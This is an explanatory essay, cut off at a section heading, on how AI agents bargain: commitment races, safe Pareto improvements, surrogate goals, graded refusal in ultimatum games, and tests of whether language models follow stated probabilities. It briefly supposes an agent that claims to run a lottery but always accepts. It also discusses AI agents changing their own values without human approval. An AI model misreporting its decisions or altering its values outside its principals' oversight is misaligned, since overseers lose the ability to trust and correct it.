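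These figures are for agents that know how often others demand 60. If two agents wrongly believe that nine in ten others settle for 40, demanding 60 seems to be worth 54 points and demanding 40 only 49. Both then demand 60, and the meeting is certain to fail.

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) that this kind of mistake is quite likely. Agents have a reason not to learn too much about one another before committing, which makes it hard to form accurate beliefs. An opponent's past behaviour may be a poor guide because it came from deals with lower stakes and the opponent has kept revising its view of others since then. DiGiovanni therefore thinks researchers should ask what agents might plausibly believe instead of assuming an equilibrium. By that standard, the 4% estimate is optimistic.

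### Models in which both sides can commit

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a 2008 model of two-sided commitment by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen. In the model, both sides may be unable to avoid committing to aggressive, incompatible demands if they can try to commit only before negotiations begin and an attempt may fail.

The possibility of failure gives each agent a reason to try to commit, whatever the other does. Suppose an attempt succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds alone takes practically all of 100 points, and two agents that both fail split the points equally. If the other agent is going to try, an agent that doesn't try gets half the points when the other fails, for an average of 10. If it does try, it takes everything 16% of the time and half the points 4% of the time, for an average of 18. So both try, and 64% of the time both succeed and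 the deal collapses. If attempts never failed, an agent that expected the other to commit would gain nothing by committing too, and could choose not to.

More generally, if each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, deals collapse with probability q². Making commitments more reliable without making them perfect therefore increases conflict in this model. The share of deals that collapse rises from 25% when q is 50% to 81% when q is 90%. This is discouraging for AI agents because reliable commitment is supposed to be their main advantage as bargainers.

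People don't behave like this, at least in the laboratory. When both sides could commit in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, nearly everyone asked for half or slightly less. But their commitments always succeeded, so the experiment didn't test the case that is most dangerous in the 2008 model.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random, after which a negotiator can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way, and agreement comes late.

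A related model, which Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, needs no commitment device. A few bargainers are truly stubborn and never accept less than a fixed share. Ordinary bargainers can gain by imitating them, since an opponent who can't tell the difference may give in. Suppose the stubborn bargainers on both sides demand 60 points out of 100. When two ordinary bargainers meet, each pretends to be stubborn and waits, and both lose from the delay. In the symmetric case, an ordinary bargainer earns only 40 points on average, the same as from conceding immediately, so the waiting uses up about 20 points. This is true even if only one bargainer in a hundred is truly stubborn. A small number of AI agents with fixed high demands could therefore make negotiations slower and less rewarding among agents that have no such demands.

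With more than two parties, the outcome depends on whether everyone has to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who announce that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a threshold they choose. Each announcement binds with some probability. There is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the value if a deal needs unanimous consent, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, even a large one. This is probably because the others can leave out a player who demands too much, much as proposers in the ultimatum game can turn to a responder with a lower threshold.

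### Whether human fairness rules slow the race

In the 40/60 example, neither agent could demand exactly half. If both can demand 50 and each expects the other to, neither gains by changing its demand. Demanding 60 would lose the deal, and demanding 40 would earn no more than demanding 50. When the sum is known and the two sides have equal claims, an equal split is the obvious choice, and agents that have learned human ideas of fairness will probably choose it.

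Agreeing on what is fair doesn't remove the advantage of committing first, however. An opponent who visibly commits to demanding 70 still gets it from an agent with a human-like threshold of 30, though the opponent could get more from an agent that accepts anything. The agent would have to refuse anything less than half to remove the advantage entirely.

Agents that punish unfair demands can end up in conflict when they measure fairness differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One thinks a demand is bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

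The two standards can give different splits even in a simple case. Suppose two companies are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and one could use all of it while the other could use only 50 hours. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 66.7 and 33.3 hours, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If each company's agent commits to the standard that gives its company more, they demand 66.7 and 50 hours. These demands add up to 116.7 hours, so both companies get nothing, even though neither agent considers itself greedy.

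In an experiment by Kim, Moser and Kagel, chips were worth more to one player than to the other. The results suggest that people would choose their standards in this way. The player whose chips were worth more could insist on 50 of the 100 chips, and the other could insist on the 75 that would equalise the money, so their demands would total 125.

People may avoid constant impasse because they accept less than they think is fair. Someone who considers 50% fair but accepts 30% is taking 60% of what she considers fair. If both companies' agents did the same, their minimums would be 40 and 30 hours, leaving 30 hours to bargain over. The chip players would need 45 and 30 chips. Minimums set this way are compatible as long as the shares the two sides consider fair add up to no more than 167% of the total. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, too, an agent's minimum is always below half, so two inequity-averse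 agents can always find an acceptable split if they agree on what an equal one would be.

The slack shrinks as agents get stricter. When future proposers can see their record, people set a threshold of roughly 40%, which is 80% of an equal split. If the chip players held out for 80% of what each considers fair, their minimums would add up to exactly 100 chips, and any further strictness would lose the deal. So a human threshold is fairly safe in this respect. A designer who responds to exploitation by raising the agent's minimum to everything it considers fair by human standards gives up the slack that made the human rule workable.

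### Thinking first and refusing to be bullied

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that superintelligent AIs would not have to hurry. An agent's only pressing deadline is the moment it reads the other side's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes before reading it. Both sides would then choose something close to an equal split.

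To allow for small errors, the essay proposes partial penalties. Suppose each side demands 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the total instead of all of it.

Within days, the essay's author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that refuses unfair demands can do better by making an exception for opponents who committed to their demands before they could have known about the exception. Those opponents didn't commit because of the exception, so yielding to them doesn't seem to encourage anyone. But if many agents make the same exception, agents again benefit from blind stubbornness and the commitment race resumes.

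In an online exchange with DiGiovanni and Wei Dai, Kokotajlo has defended a different kind of protection, a nearly absolute rule against being exploited. An agent with this rule would reject any course of action that looked too much like giving in to exploitation. The rule would have to catch deals that a clever opponent had designed to evade it, without blocking too many good ones. If enough agents had such defences, bullying would mostly waste resources and start fights, and agents would have less reason to race.

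DiGiovanni objected that this works only if would-be exploiters adjust to it. They may already have reasoned that compromise would weaken their bargaining power, and committed to never accepting a fair deal. (The same problem affects graded refusal, in which an agent accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.) Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, since exploitation means the other side benefits, but agreed that it could still suffer badly. The two positions are close, since a refusal rule can stop an opponent from profiting without preventing the impasse.

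Dai asked why AI systems that learn from people or defer to them would handle threats well, since people give in to empty threats and governments negotiate with terrorists. Future threats may also be unlike anything human instincts or history have prepared us for. Kokotajlo conceded that AIs that defer to humans would be about as competent as those humans, but he thought that AIs that learn from people could in principle surpass them. He also pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. He expected AIs with human-level competence to squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually settle on norms and institutions.

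The kidnapping example supports Dai's worry as much as it answers it. People's instincts about threats work tolerably well because police and courts make up for their weaknesses, and copying the instincts doesn't give an agent that protection. People are also bad at binding themselves, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues showed. An AI that combines a human sense of fairness with perfect commitment would apply the human rule in conditions people have rarely faced.

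### Why conditional commitments don't settle it

AI agents might escape the race by making their commitments conditional on each other's. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another, which makes the pair of programs a program equilibrium.

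DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) applies the idea to bargaining and drops the assumption that players choose their programs at the same time. Before bargaining begins, each agent can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close channels through which it might learn of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. For example, it might commit never to accept less than half and choose the rest of its program later. Once both agents know each other's final program, the programs determine their demands. If the demands are incompatible, each agent does what it said it would do if there was no deal. The model has only two agents and leaves out reputation and private information, so it fits a single large negotiation better than a marketplace.

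DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"* why an agent can do worse by looking at the other's program before choosing its own. In the 40/60 game, agent A can include a rule to demand 60 if agent B looked first, because looking suggests that B intends to adapt. B then gets 40. If B instead locks in 60 without looking, it expects to get more than 40 on average as long as it thinks the chance that A has also locked in 60 is below one third.

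B could also write a program that demands 60 but drops to 40 if the demands would clash. A then has a reason to demand 60 from any program that backs down. B may then prefer a program that never backs down, and A can reason the same way. They also cannot rely on thinking alike, because two agents with the same theory of rational choice may still differ in their evidence or in how they see the situation.

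### Renegotiating without backing down

DiGiovanni and others are pursuing a remedy in 2026 that changes what happens when demands clash, rather than trying to make them compatible. The remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

Such an improvement can be built with a renegotiation program, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) analyse in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. The program contains the agent's original bargaining strategy. It checks whether the other side is also using a renegotiation program and works out what the two original strategies would do against each other. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original strategy.

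In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Both assistants insist on their own person's favourite slot, expecting the other to yield, so there is no meeting and both people get 0. If the assistants used renegotiation programs that both proposed slot 3 when their demands clashed, each person would get 1. Neither assistant would have to accept the other's demand as reasonable, or give up its own demand while the other might still yield.

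The agents therefore don't need to share an idea of fairness to use this method. They only need to agree that some outcome is better for both of them than the one they are about to get. For example, two countries on the brink of war could instead hold a lottery for the territory, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning the war, even if they still disagreed about who deserved it.

A renegotiation program also avoids the weakness of a program that backs down. It renegotiates only if the other program makes the same demands that it would have made against the original strategy, so an opponent who raises his demands because he expects renegotiation loses the chance to renegotiate.

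Without such a condition, making conflict less damaging can leave both sides worse off. Under the partial penalties in the 2025 essay, two agents that both demand 60 would each get 20 points instead of nothing. If agents still demanded 60 a fifth of the time, their average earnings would rise from 48 to 48.8. But because demanding 60 is now less risky, each agent does so a third of the time in the new equilibrium, and average earnings fall to 46.7.

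### Keeping the incentives the same

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, deal with this problem by improving every outcome in proportion. In their version of Chicken, each player names a move, and binding agreements turn the pair of named moves into real actions and payments.

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
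|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This leaves each player's incentives unchanged, so the players have no reason to play differently, and nobody does worse in any of the four cases. The extra value comes from an outcome worth 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. The second player would normally never choose it, but the first can now compensate the second for doing so.

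Naming "dare" has to remain dangerous, or both players would do it more often. When both name it, the agreement therefore makes them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12. Agreeing to toss a coin to decide who swerves would avoid all crashes, but a player confident of winning the original game would refuse.

This doesn't work for the 40/60 game, because every successful outcome already pays out all 100 points, leaving no unused value to share. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions, no such improvement exists for this game, even with payments between the players. But they also describe a scheme that does work, using an outside investor.

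Suppose the agents in the 40/60 game sell an investor the right to collect all 100 points whenever both demand 60. If that happens 4% of the time, the right is worth 4 points. The agents receive 2 each in advance, which raises their average from 48 to 50. They still get nothing from the 100 points when their demands clash, so they have no reason to demand more than before. The investor mustn't be able to influence the agents, and the agents mustn't learn the price until after they make their demands, in case it affects their beliefs about each other. The investor still takes a risk, because they have to estimate how often demands will clash.

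### Deflecting threats

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless the company's agent gives up a market. The company can make its agent care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the company is unharmed.

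Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it or using a three-prompt procedure. In that procedure, the model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless, which might otherwise make the model less willing to give in. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

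The experiment shows that a model can respond consistently, but it doesn't show that a rival would believe the model cares about burned money. A rival who doubts this will go back to threatening the company. Since the rival's chance of success stays the same, a surrogate goal reduces the damage from threats but doesn't get the company a better deal.

### What remains open

Even if a safe Pareto improvement would help everybody, each agent has to want to take part. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) sets out the conditions for this. Agents may disagree about which improvement to adopt, because an improvement may favour one side more than the other, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements available in many more randomly generated games, but also made it harder to agree on one.

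DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution. They show that, under certain assumptions, each player would be willing to use a program that guarantees both at least the payoff from their least favourite efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that is 1 each. The guarantee is worth nothing to an agent splitting $100, because its least favourite efficient outcome is the other side taking all $100, which leaves it no better off than a failed deal would. If the agents had also locked in a legal battle that would cost each of them $30, the guarantee would save each at least $30. The result therefore mainly protects against destructive conflict, and offers little to a shopping agent that loses a sale.

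The result also assumes that agents choose their programs independently and can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Without that check, an agent can't tell whether the other has raised its demands because it expects to renegotiate. Each agent must also believe that opponents who refuse to renegotiate won't bargain harder against agents willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's agenda acknowledges that one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but nobody has yet confirmed it.

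The requirement to leave demands unchanged is also ambiguous. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent wouldn't. Its demand doesn't depend on the opponent's choice, but the prospect of less harmful conflict has led it to demand more. Researchers disagree about whether the agent must also avoid this kind of change.

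Finally, agents or their developers could rule out these methods by accident. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but this would also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when nobody can be reached. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, an agent that has already locked in a minimum demand may be too late to adopt one.

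## Refusal rules designed for artificial agents

An artificial agent facing an ultimatum can answer by lottery, accepting a poor offer only some of the time, whereas a person can only say yes or no. A lottery avoids some of the impasses that fixed minimums cause, but it works only under fairly demanding conditions.

### Refusing every unfair deal

An agent that accepts every offer encourages tiny ones, and an agent with a human-like cut-off of 3 units out of 10 encourages offers of 3. A 2024 proposal would instead have AIs always enforce fairness. If another agent tries to take an unfairly large share, the AI looks for a way to deny that agent its gains and uses it, even if the AI also ends up with nothing. In an ultimatum game over 10 units, the AI would refuse anything below 5. The proposal also covers every other kind of dealing, including dealings with a much stronger AI.

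An AI that cares only whether the result is fair would refuse an unfair offer even when the other side can no longer change its demand. The proposal's author concedes that this is technically irrational. But it could end an arms race, because nobody would gain by building a cleverer or more stubborn negotiator to face such an AI.

As in a commitment race, two agents that follow this rule but have different ideas of fairness may both end up with nothing. A comment on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), an online discussion, explains why calculation can't settle such disputes. In its example, Alice wants to split some apples evenly, but Bob says that an apple counts for twice as much on his scale of value as on hers. Anyone can double all the numbers on their scale without changing how they behave, so the idea of a fair split has to come from outside the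 game.

### Deriving graded refusal

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a rule that could work despite such disagreements. In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They earn 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if neither ever does. One program will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the other cooperates in all four, which would give it 14 points and the other 9. The second program would do better by accepting 9 than by getting 8, but if it were known to accept 9, it would never be offered 12.

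Yudkowsky proposes that a program accept a bargain that seems unfair only if the other side also gets less than its fair amount. For example, the program would accept 10 for itself and 11 for its opponent, because the opponent could have had 12 by being fair.

The ultimatum game has no compromises of this kind, but a lottery can create them. Suppose the agent thinks a fair split would leave the proposer with f, and he makes an offer that would leave him with k, which is more. If the agent accepts with probability p, he earns pk on average. He gains nothing from being unfair as long as

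pk < f, that is, p < f/k.

Under graded refusal, the agent accepts an unfair offer with a probability just below f/k, where f is the proposer's fair share and k is the amount the proposer would keep. If the sum is 10 and an even split is fair, the agent accepts a 6:4 offer just under 5/6 of the time and a 9:1 offer just under 5/9 of the time. In Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016), the agent accepts the 6:4 offer 83% of the time, so the proposer averages 4.98 and the agent 3.32.

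The table gives the limiting values for graded refusal. For comparison, the last two columns use acceptance rates from a human experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer to the agent | Agent accepts just under | Proposer's average | Agent's average | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% (always accepts) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 79% | 4.74 |
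| 3 | 71% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 63% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 56% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 20% | 1.80 |

People accept an offer of 4 about as often as the formula prescribes, but they accept lower offers far less often. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense when some responders are lenient. Suppose most agents accept an offer of 3 with 70% probability, so that offering 3 earns the proposer 4.90 on average. If more than one agent in 14 instead accepts it with 90% probability, a proposer who can't tell the agents apart earns more by offering 3 than by offering half. The other agents then have to refuse low offers more often to keep them unprofitable.

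The acceptance rate must stay below f/k because at exactly f/k the proposer would earn the same from 9:1 as from an even split, and might choose 9:1 out of spite. Yudkowsky widens the margin as offers get worse, so that the proposer's average earnings gradually decline, but a small decline is enough. One reader of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. That also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but the agent would accept an offer of 4 only 40% of the time, so many more deals would fail.

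Some waste seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste and also give nobody a reason to lie about what they want. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the 2013 idea and proves that, under certain continuity conditions, there is always an outcome that no player regards as exploitation. In one example, full cooperation would earn two players 1 each, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 while the other gets 0.8. If either player gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other get slightly less than 0.8. Under these rules, each ends up with about 0.77, which is worse than full cooperation but much better than the zero they would get without cooperating.

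### The four rules on the same cases

The next table compares the rules in a game over 10 units, with offers made in whole units. Each cell gives the agent's average earnings, then the proposer's.

| Rule | Proposer knows the rule and wants only money | Proposer insists on 6:4 because he thinks it is fair | Proposer doesn't know the rule and offers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 and 9 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 8 |
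| Fixed cut-off of 3 | 3 and 7 | 4 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Always refuse unfair deals | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Graded refusal | 5 and 5 | 3.3 and 5 | 1.3 and 5 |

The middle case is the best argument for graded refusal. A cut-off at 5 leaves both sides with nothing, while graded refusal leaves the proposer with about 5 and the agent with 3.3. But this advantage exists only if the proposer will not raise his offer. If he thinks 6:4 is fair but would rather offer 5 than lose the deal, a published cut-off gets the agent 5.

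Graded refusal also reduces the damage when both sides want too much. Suppose each agent thinks it deserves 60 points out of 100, and one proposes 60:40 in its own favour. The other thinks 40 would be fair for the proposer, so it accepts just under two thirds of the time. The proposer then averages about 40 points and the responder about 27, whereas two rigid agents would get nothing.

Graded refusal still depends on proposers knowing the rule, but less than a strict cut-off does. Suppose proposers who don't know the rule offer 4 out of 10. An agent that insists on 4 always gets it. An agent using graded refusal gets 5 from informed proposers and averages 3.33 from the others, so it does better than the first agent when more than 40% of proposers know the rule. An agent that refuses anything below 5 gets nothing from uninformed proposers, so more than 80% must know the rule for it to do better.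 For any usual offer below half, graded refusal beats taking that offer when the share of proposers who know the rule exceeds the offer's share of the sum. A cut-off at half needs twice as many proposers to know the rule.

### Knowing what the deal is worth

The formula uses k, the amount the proposer would keep, which the agent often has to guess. Suppose the agent believes the sum is 10, asks for 5 and follows the table of acceptance rates, but the sum is really 8. The proposer would keep only 3 by offering 5. If he offered 1, the agent would accept five times in nine and he would keep 7 each time, for an average of 3.9. The rule therefore rewards the proposer for making the lowest offers, and the agent averages 0.56 when a strict cut-off at 5 could have earned it 5.

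Underestimating the sum is less harmful. If the sum is really 12, the proposer does best by offering 5, so the agent gets 5 instead of a fair share of 6.

An agent that is unsure of the sum can therefore calculate its acceptance rate from the smallest plausible value. If that is 8, it should accept an offer of 4 less than 3/4 of the time and an offer of 1 less than 3/7 of the time. If the sum might be barely more than 5, the rate for any offer below 5 falls almost to zero, and the agent returns to a strict cut-off. This fits Samin's advice not to give in at all to a threat from someone whose payoffs you don't know.

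The agent may also be unsure what the other side has taken. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, analyses a player who claims resources and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of the claim. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and a noisier signal makes it more likely. If they deal repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the signal, but may not be able to when only the responder sees it. An agent should therefore tell a proposer what it thinks the proposer has demanded.

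If the proposer gets o when the agent refuses, the acceptance rate has to stay below (f − o)/(k − o). Suppose the two are dividing 10 units and he could get 2 elsewhere, so the deal adds 8 to what they would otherwise have. Splitting that gain equally gives him 6 and the agent 4. If he offers 3 and would keep 7, the agent should accept less than 4/5 of the time. If it ignored his alternative and accepted 6/7 of the time, he would average about 6.3, which is more than the 6 he would get from a fair offer.

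### When the proposer can try again

Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that reducing what the other side gets from an unfair bargain does no good if they can go next door and get the same offer again. A lottery has the same weakness, and the agent next door might be a copy of the first. Suppose a proposer can offer 6:4 up to three times, and the agent, or a new copy of it, makes a fresh draw each time. All three offers fail only once in 216 times, so the proposer expects about 5.97. Offering 9:1 up to three times would earn him even more, 8.2 on average.

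If the agent knows there will be three tries, it can accept 6:4 only 45% of the time on each, for an overall acceptance rate of about 5/6. Or it could draw one random number and use it for the whole negotiation. Repeating an offer would then achieve nothing, but the proposer could start at 9:1 and offer one more unit after each refusal, up to 5:5. He would average 7.7 units and the agent 2.3.

A proposer can exploit the lottery if he can make another offer after a refusal. He risks nothing by trying 9:1 first, because he can still fall back on 5:5. A commenter on Samin's post calculated that offering 9:1 once, then 5:5 if refused, gives the proposer about 7.2 on average and the agent about 2.8. Samin proposes that the agent refuse the early offers outright, explain its rule, and use the lottery only for the last offer.

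It isn't always clear which offer is the last. Another commenter imagined a buyer who walks away, finds that his alternative is worse than he thought, and comes back with a better offer. The agent loses a good deal if it refuses to reopen talks, but if it agrees, other buyers can fake the same story. Nobody in the discussion had a general solution.

### Running the lottery

Language models are bad at following a stated probability. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six current models to choose one of two options with a given probability. When reasoning was on and the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely option, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but six of 960 replies. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same general weakness in earlier models.

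Graded refusal would fail in a model that always picks the more likely option. When 5 out of 10 is fair, the prescribed acceptance rate is above one half for every positive offer, so the model would accept them all.

Showing the models their previous choices didn't solve the problem, because some began to fill quotas. When told to choose an option a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-decision sequences. Random draws would have produced about 12 such sequences. An opponent who could see such an agent's record might wait until it had used up its refusals before making a low offer.

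A random-number tool largely fixed this, cutting the average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3 points. But in a separate game where the models had to choose their own strategies, some often didn't use the tool. Foster recommends giving the model both the probability and the tool when the right probability is known. An operator could go further and have ordinary software calculate the probability and make the draw, so that the model only has to read the offer.

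The principal also has to accept the result. When the draw comes up "refuse", she loses an offer and will be tempted to draw again. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes promising a manager to stay with 100% probability after the highest performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% if placed on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and a roll of a ten-sided die came up "stay". The manager never saw the roll, though the employee had offered to fix the draw beforehand in a way that could be checked later.

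Without such a check, an agent that promises to accept 6:4 five times in six but always accepts looks honest for a long time. An honest agent has a 16% chance of accepting ten such offers in a row and a 1% chance of accepting 25 in a row.

### Would a public cut-off do as well?

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that a lottery can't get a higher offer from a rational proposer than a fixed threshold would, and that it encourages optimists to gamble on a low offer. The first point is right for proposers who know the rule and want only money, and a fixed threshold is also easier to verify. The case for the lottery therefore depends on proposers who don't know the rule or who care about more than money.

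Suppose some proposers insist on a 6:4 split whether the agent uses a cut-off or graded refusal. Others would offer 5 to an agent with a cut-off, but would gamble on 6:4 against graded refusal because the agent sometimes accepts it. Compared with a cut-off, graded refusal earns the agent 3.3 more from each stubborn proposer and 1.7 less from each gambler. It is therefore better unless gamblers outnumber stubborn proposers by more than two to one. No experiment has measured that ratio for AI agents.

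The formula lets an agent declare that 8 out of 10 is its fair share, and an informed proposer who only wants money would pay it. But proposers can use lotteries too. Yudkowsky suggests that when a responder demands 9, the proposer should offer 9 at most 55% of the time, so that the responder averages less than the 5 it could have had by being reasonable. If enough proposers do this, agents no longer gain from defining fairness greedily.

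A proposer built never to give in to threats might also treat graded refusal as a threat, since the agent is announcing that it will sometimes hurt both sides. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* raises this problem, and the commenters disagree on the answer. Several distinguish demanding a fair share from demanding more, but that distinction works only if both agents agree on what is fair. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* treats refusing an offer of 4 with 17% probability as following a systematic rule that others can learn, rather than as useful irrationality, though a proposer who hasn't learned the rule has no reason to care about the difference.

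### Changing one's mind about what is fair

An agent that loses many deals might conclude that its idea of fairness is unusual and therefore lower its demands. A commenter asked Samin whether this would make the agent exploitable again. Samin replied that revising makes sense for children who are learning how much effort different tasks take. But an agent dealing with strangers, Samin said, should probably not revise its standard, and certainly not towards an asymmetric one.

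In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem with trained agents. In one of their games, two players can coordinate on payoffs of 4 and 1 or of 2 and 2, and otherwise get nothing. An agent that maximises the total prefers the first result, while one that dislikes inequality prefers the second. Agents that had each learned only one standard often failed to coordinate. Agents that could switch standards did much better, and failed only when they had no standard in common. But an agent willing to use either standard ended up with the one its less flexible partner preferred.

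Graded refusal makes revision especially risky because an opponent loses almost nothing by putting pressure on the agent. An opponent who repeatedly offers 4 to an agent with a cut-off at 5 loses 5 units per deal. Against graded refusal, the same offer earns him almost as much on average as offering half. If the agent eventually decides that 6:4 is fair, he gains a unit on every later deal. If the agent accepted 6:4 only 75% of the time, he would lose an average of half a unit per attempt, but the agent's own average would fall to 3.

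A safer policy is for the agent to revise its view of a fair split only in response to evidence about the deal itself, such as a receipt showing higher costs. The number of counterparties who insist on 6:4 isn't evidence that 6:4 is fair, especially if they are copies of the same program.

### Opponents who don't respond to incentives

Some opponents will make the same demand whatever the agent does. Samin calls them stones and would treat them like anyone else, because making exceptions for them encourages others to become stones. A commenter pointed out that a driver should swerve for a real boulder, so opponents have an incentive to look like one. Another noted that a company can send a representative with no authority to negotiate, as customer service departments do. Samin replies that the agent should consider why the obstacle is there. It can give way to a natural boulder, but not to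 one that somebody put there expecting the agent to give way.

The distinction is sensible, but an agent often can't tell which kind of boulder it is facing. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) adds that, as in commitment races, the opponent may have fixed its demand without looking at the agent's policy.

In the ultimatum game, graded refusal at least limits the agent's losses. Against someone who will always offer 4, the agent loses an average of 0.67 per deal compared with accepting, while with a cut-off at 5 it loses 4. We can think of the agent as taking this loss to avoid encouraging other proposers to make the same demand.

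A refusal rule can lose an agent much more when failure is destructive. Samin uses a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who forces the other to swerve gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would gain 2 on average. When the other driver has committed to going straight, Samin's rule is to swerve 97% of the time, which leaves the other driver with less than 2 on average. The agent then loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerves and 100 if it always crashes. But a 3% chance of a crash is a lot to accept if the crash is a war. Safe Pareto improvements could make such failures less harmful where both sides can adopt them.

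### A rule that depends on the situation

Since each rule does badly in some situations, an agent could choose among them for each deal. It would start with its principal's instructions. She may be willing to give up money to avoid insulting terms, or she may need a particular deal too much to accept even a small chance of losing it. If she has said nothing, the agent should assume that she wants money and refuse only when refusing protects her earnings.

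The agent would then turn down anything worse than its outside option and judge fairness only by the gains above both sides' outside options. While further offers are possible, it would refuse unfair ones and ask for a fair split. It would wait until the last offer to consider whether its refusal rule could have influenced this proposer or could influence later ones. If so, it would use graded refusal, and otherwise it would accept.

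The table applies this to an offer of $20 out of $100, when an even split is fair and, except in the first row, neither side has an outside option.

| Situation | Response to the offer of $20 |
|---|---|
| The principal can get $30 elsewhere | Refuse |
| The proposer can make another offer | Refuse and ask for $50 |
| Last offer, and the proposer could have read the rule | Accept just under 62.5% of the time |
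| Last offer, the proposer couldn't have known the rule, but later proposers will see the result | Use the same lottery if it should raise later earnings by more than $7.50 |
| Last offer, the proposer couldn't have known the rule, and nobody will see the result | Accept |
| The principal can't risk losing this deal | Accept, unless another offer is certain |

The lottery costs the principal $7.50 on average, since accepting would earn her $20 and the lottery earns her an average of $12.50. If many copies of the agent share a reputation, the later earnings should include the other copies' earnings only if the principal would receive them or has agreed to pay for other people's benefit. The agent should also be sceptical when a proposer says an offer is his last, and give more weight to a deadline that neither side controls.

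### Would proposers exploit the private exception?

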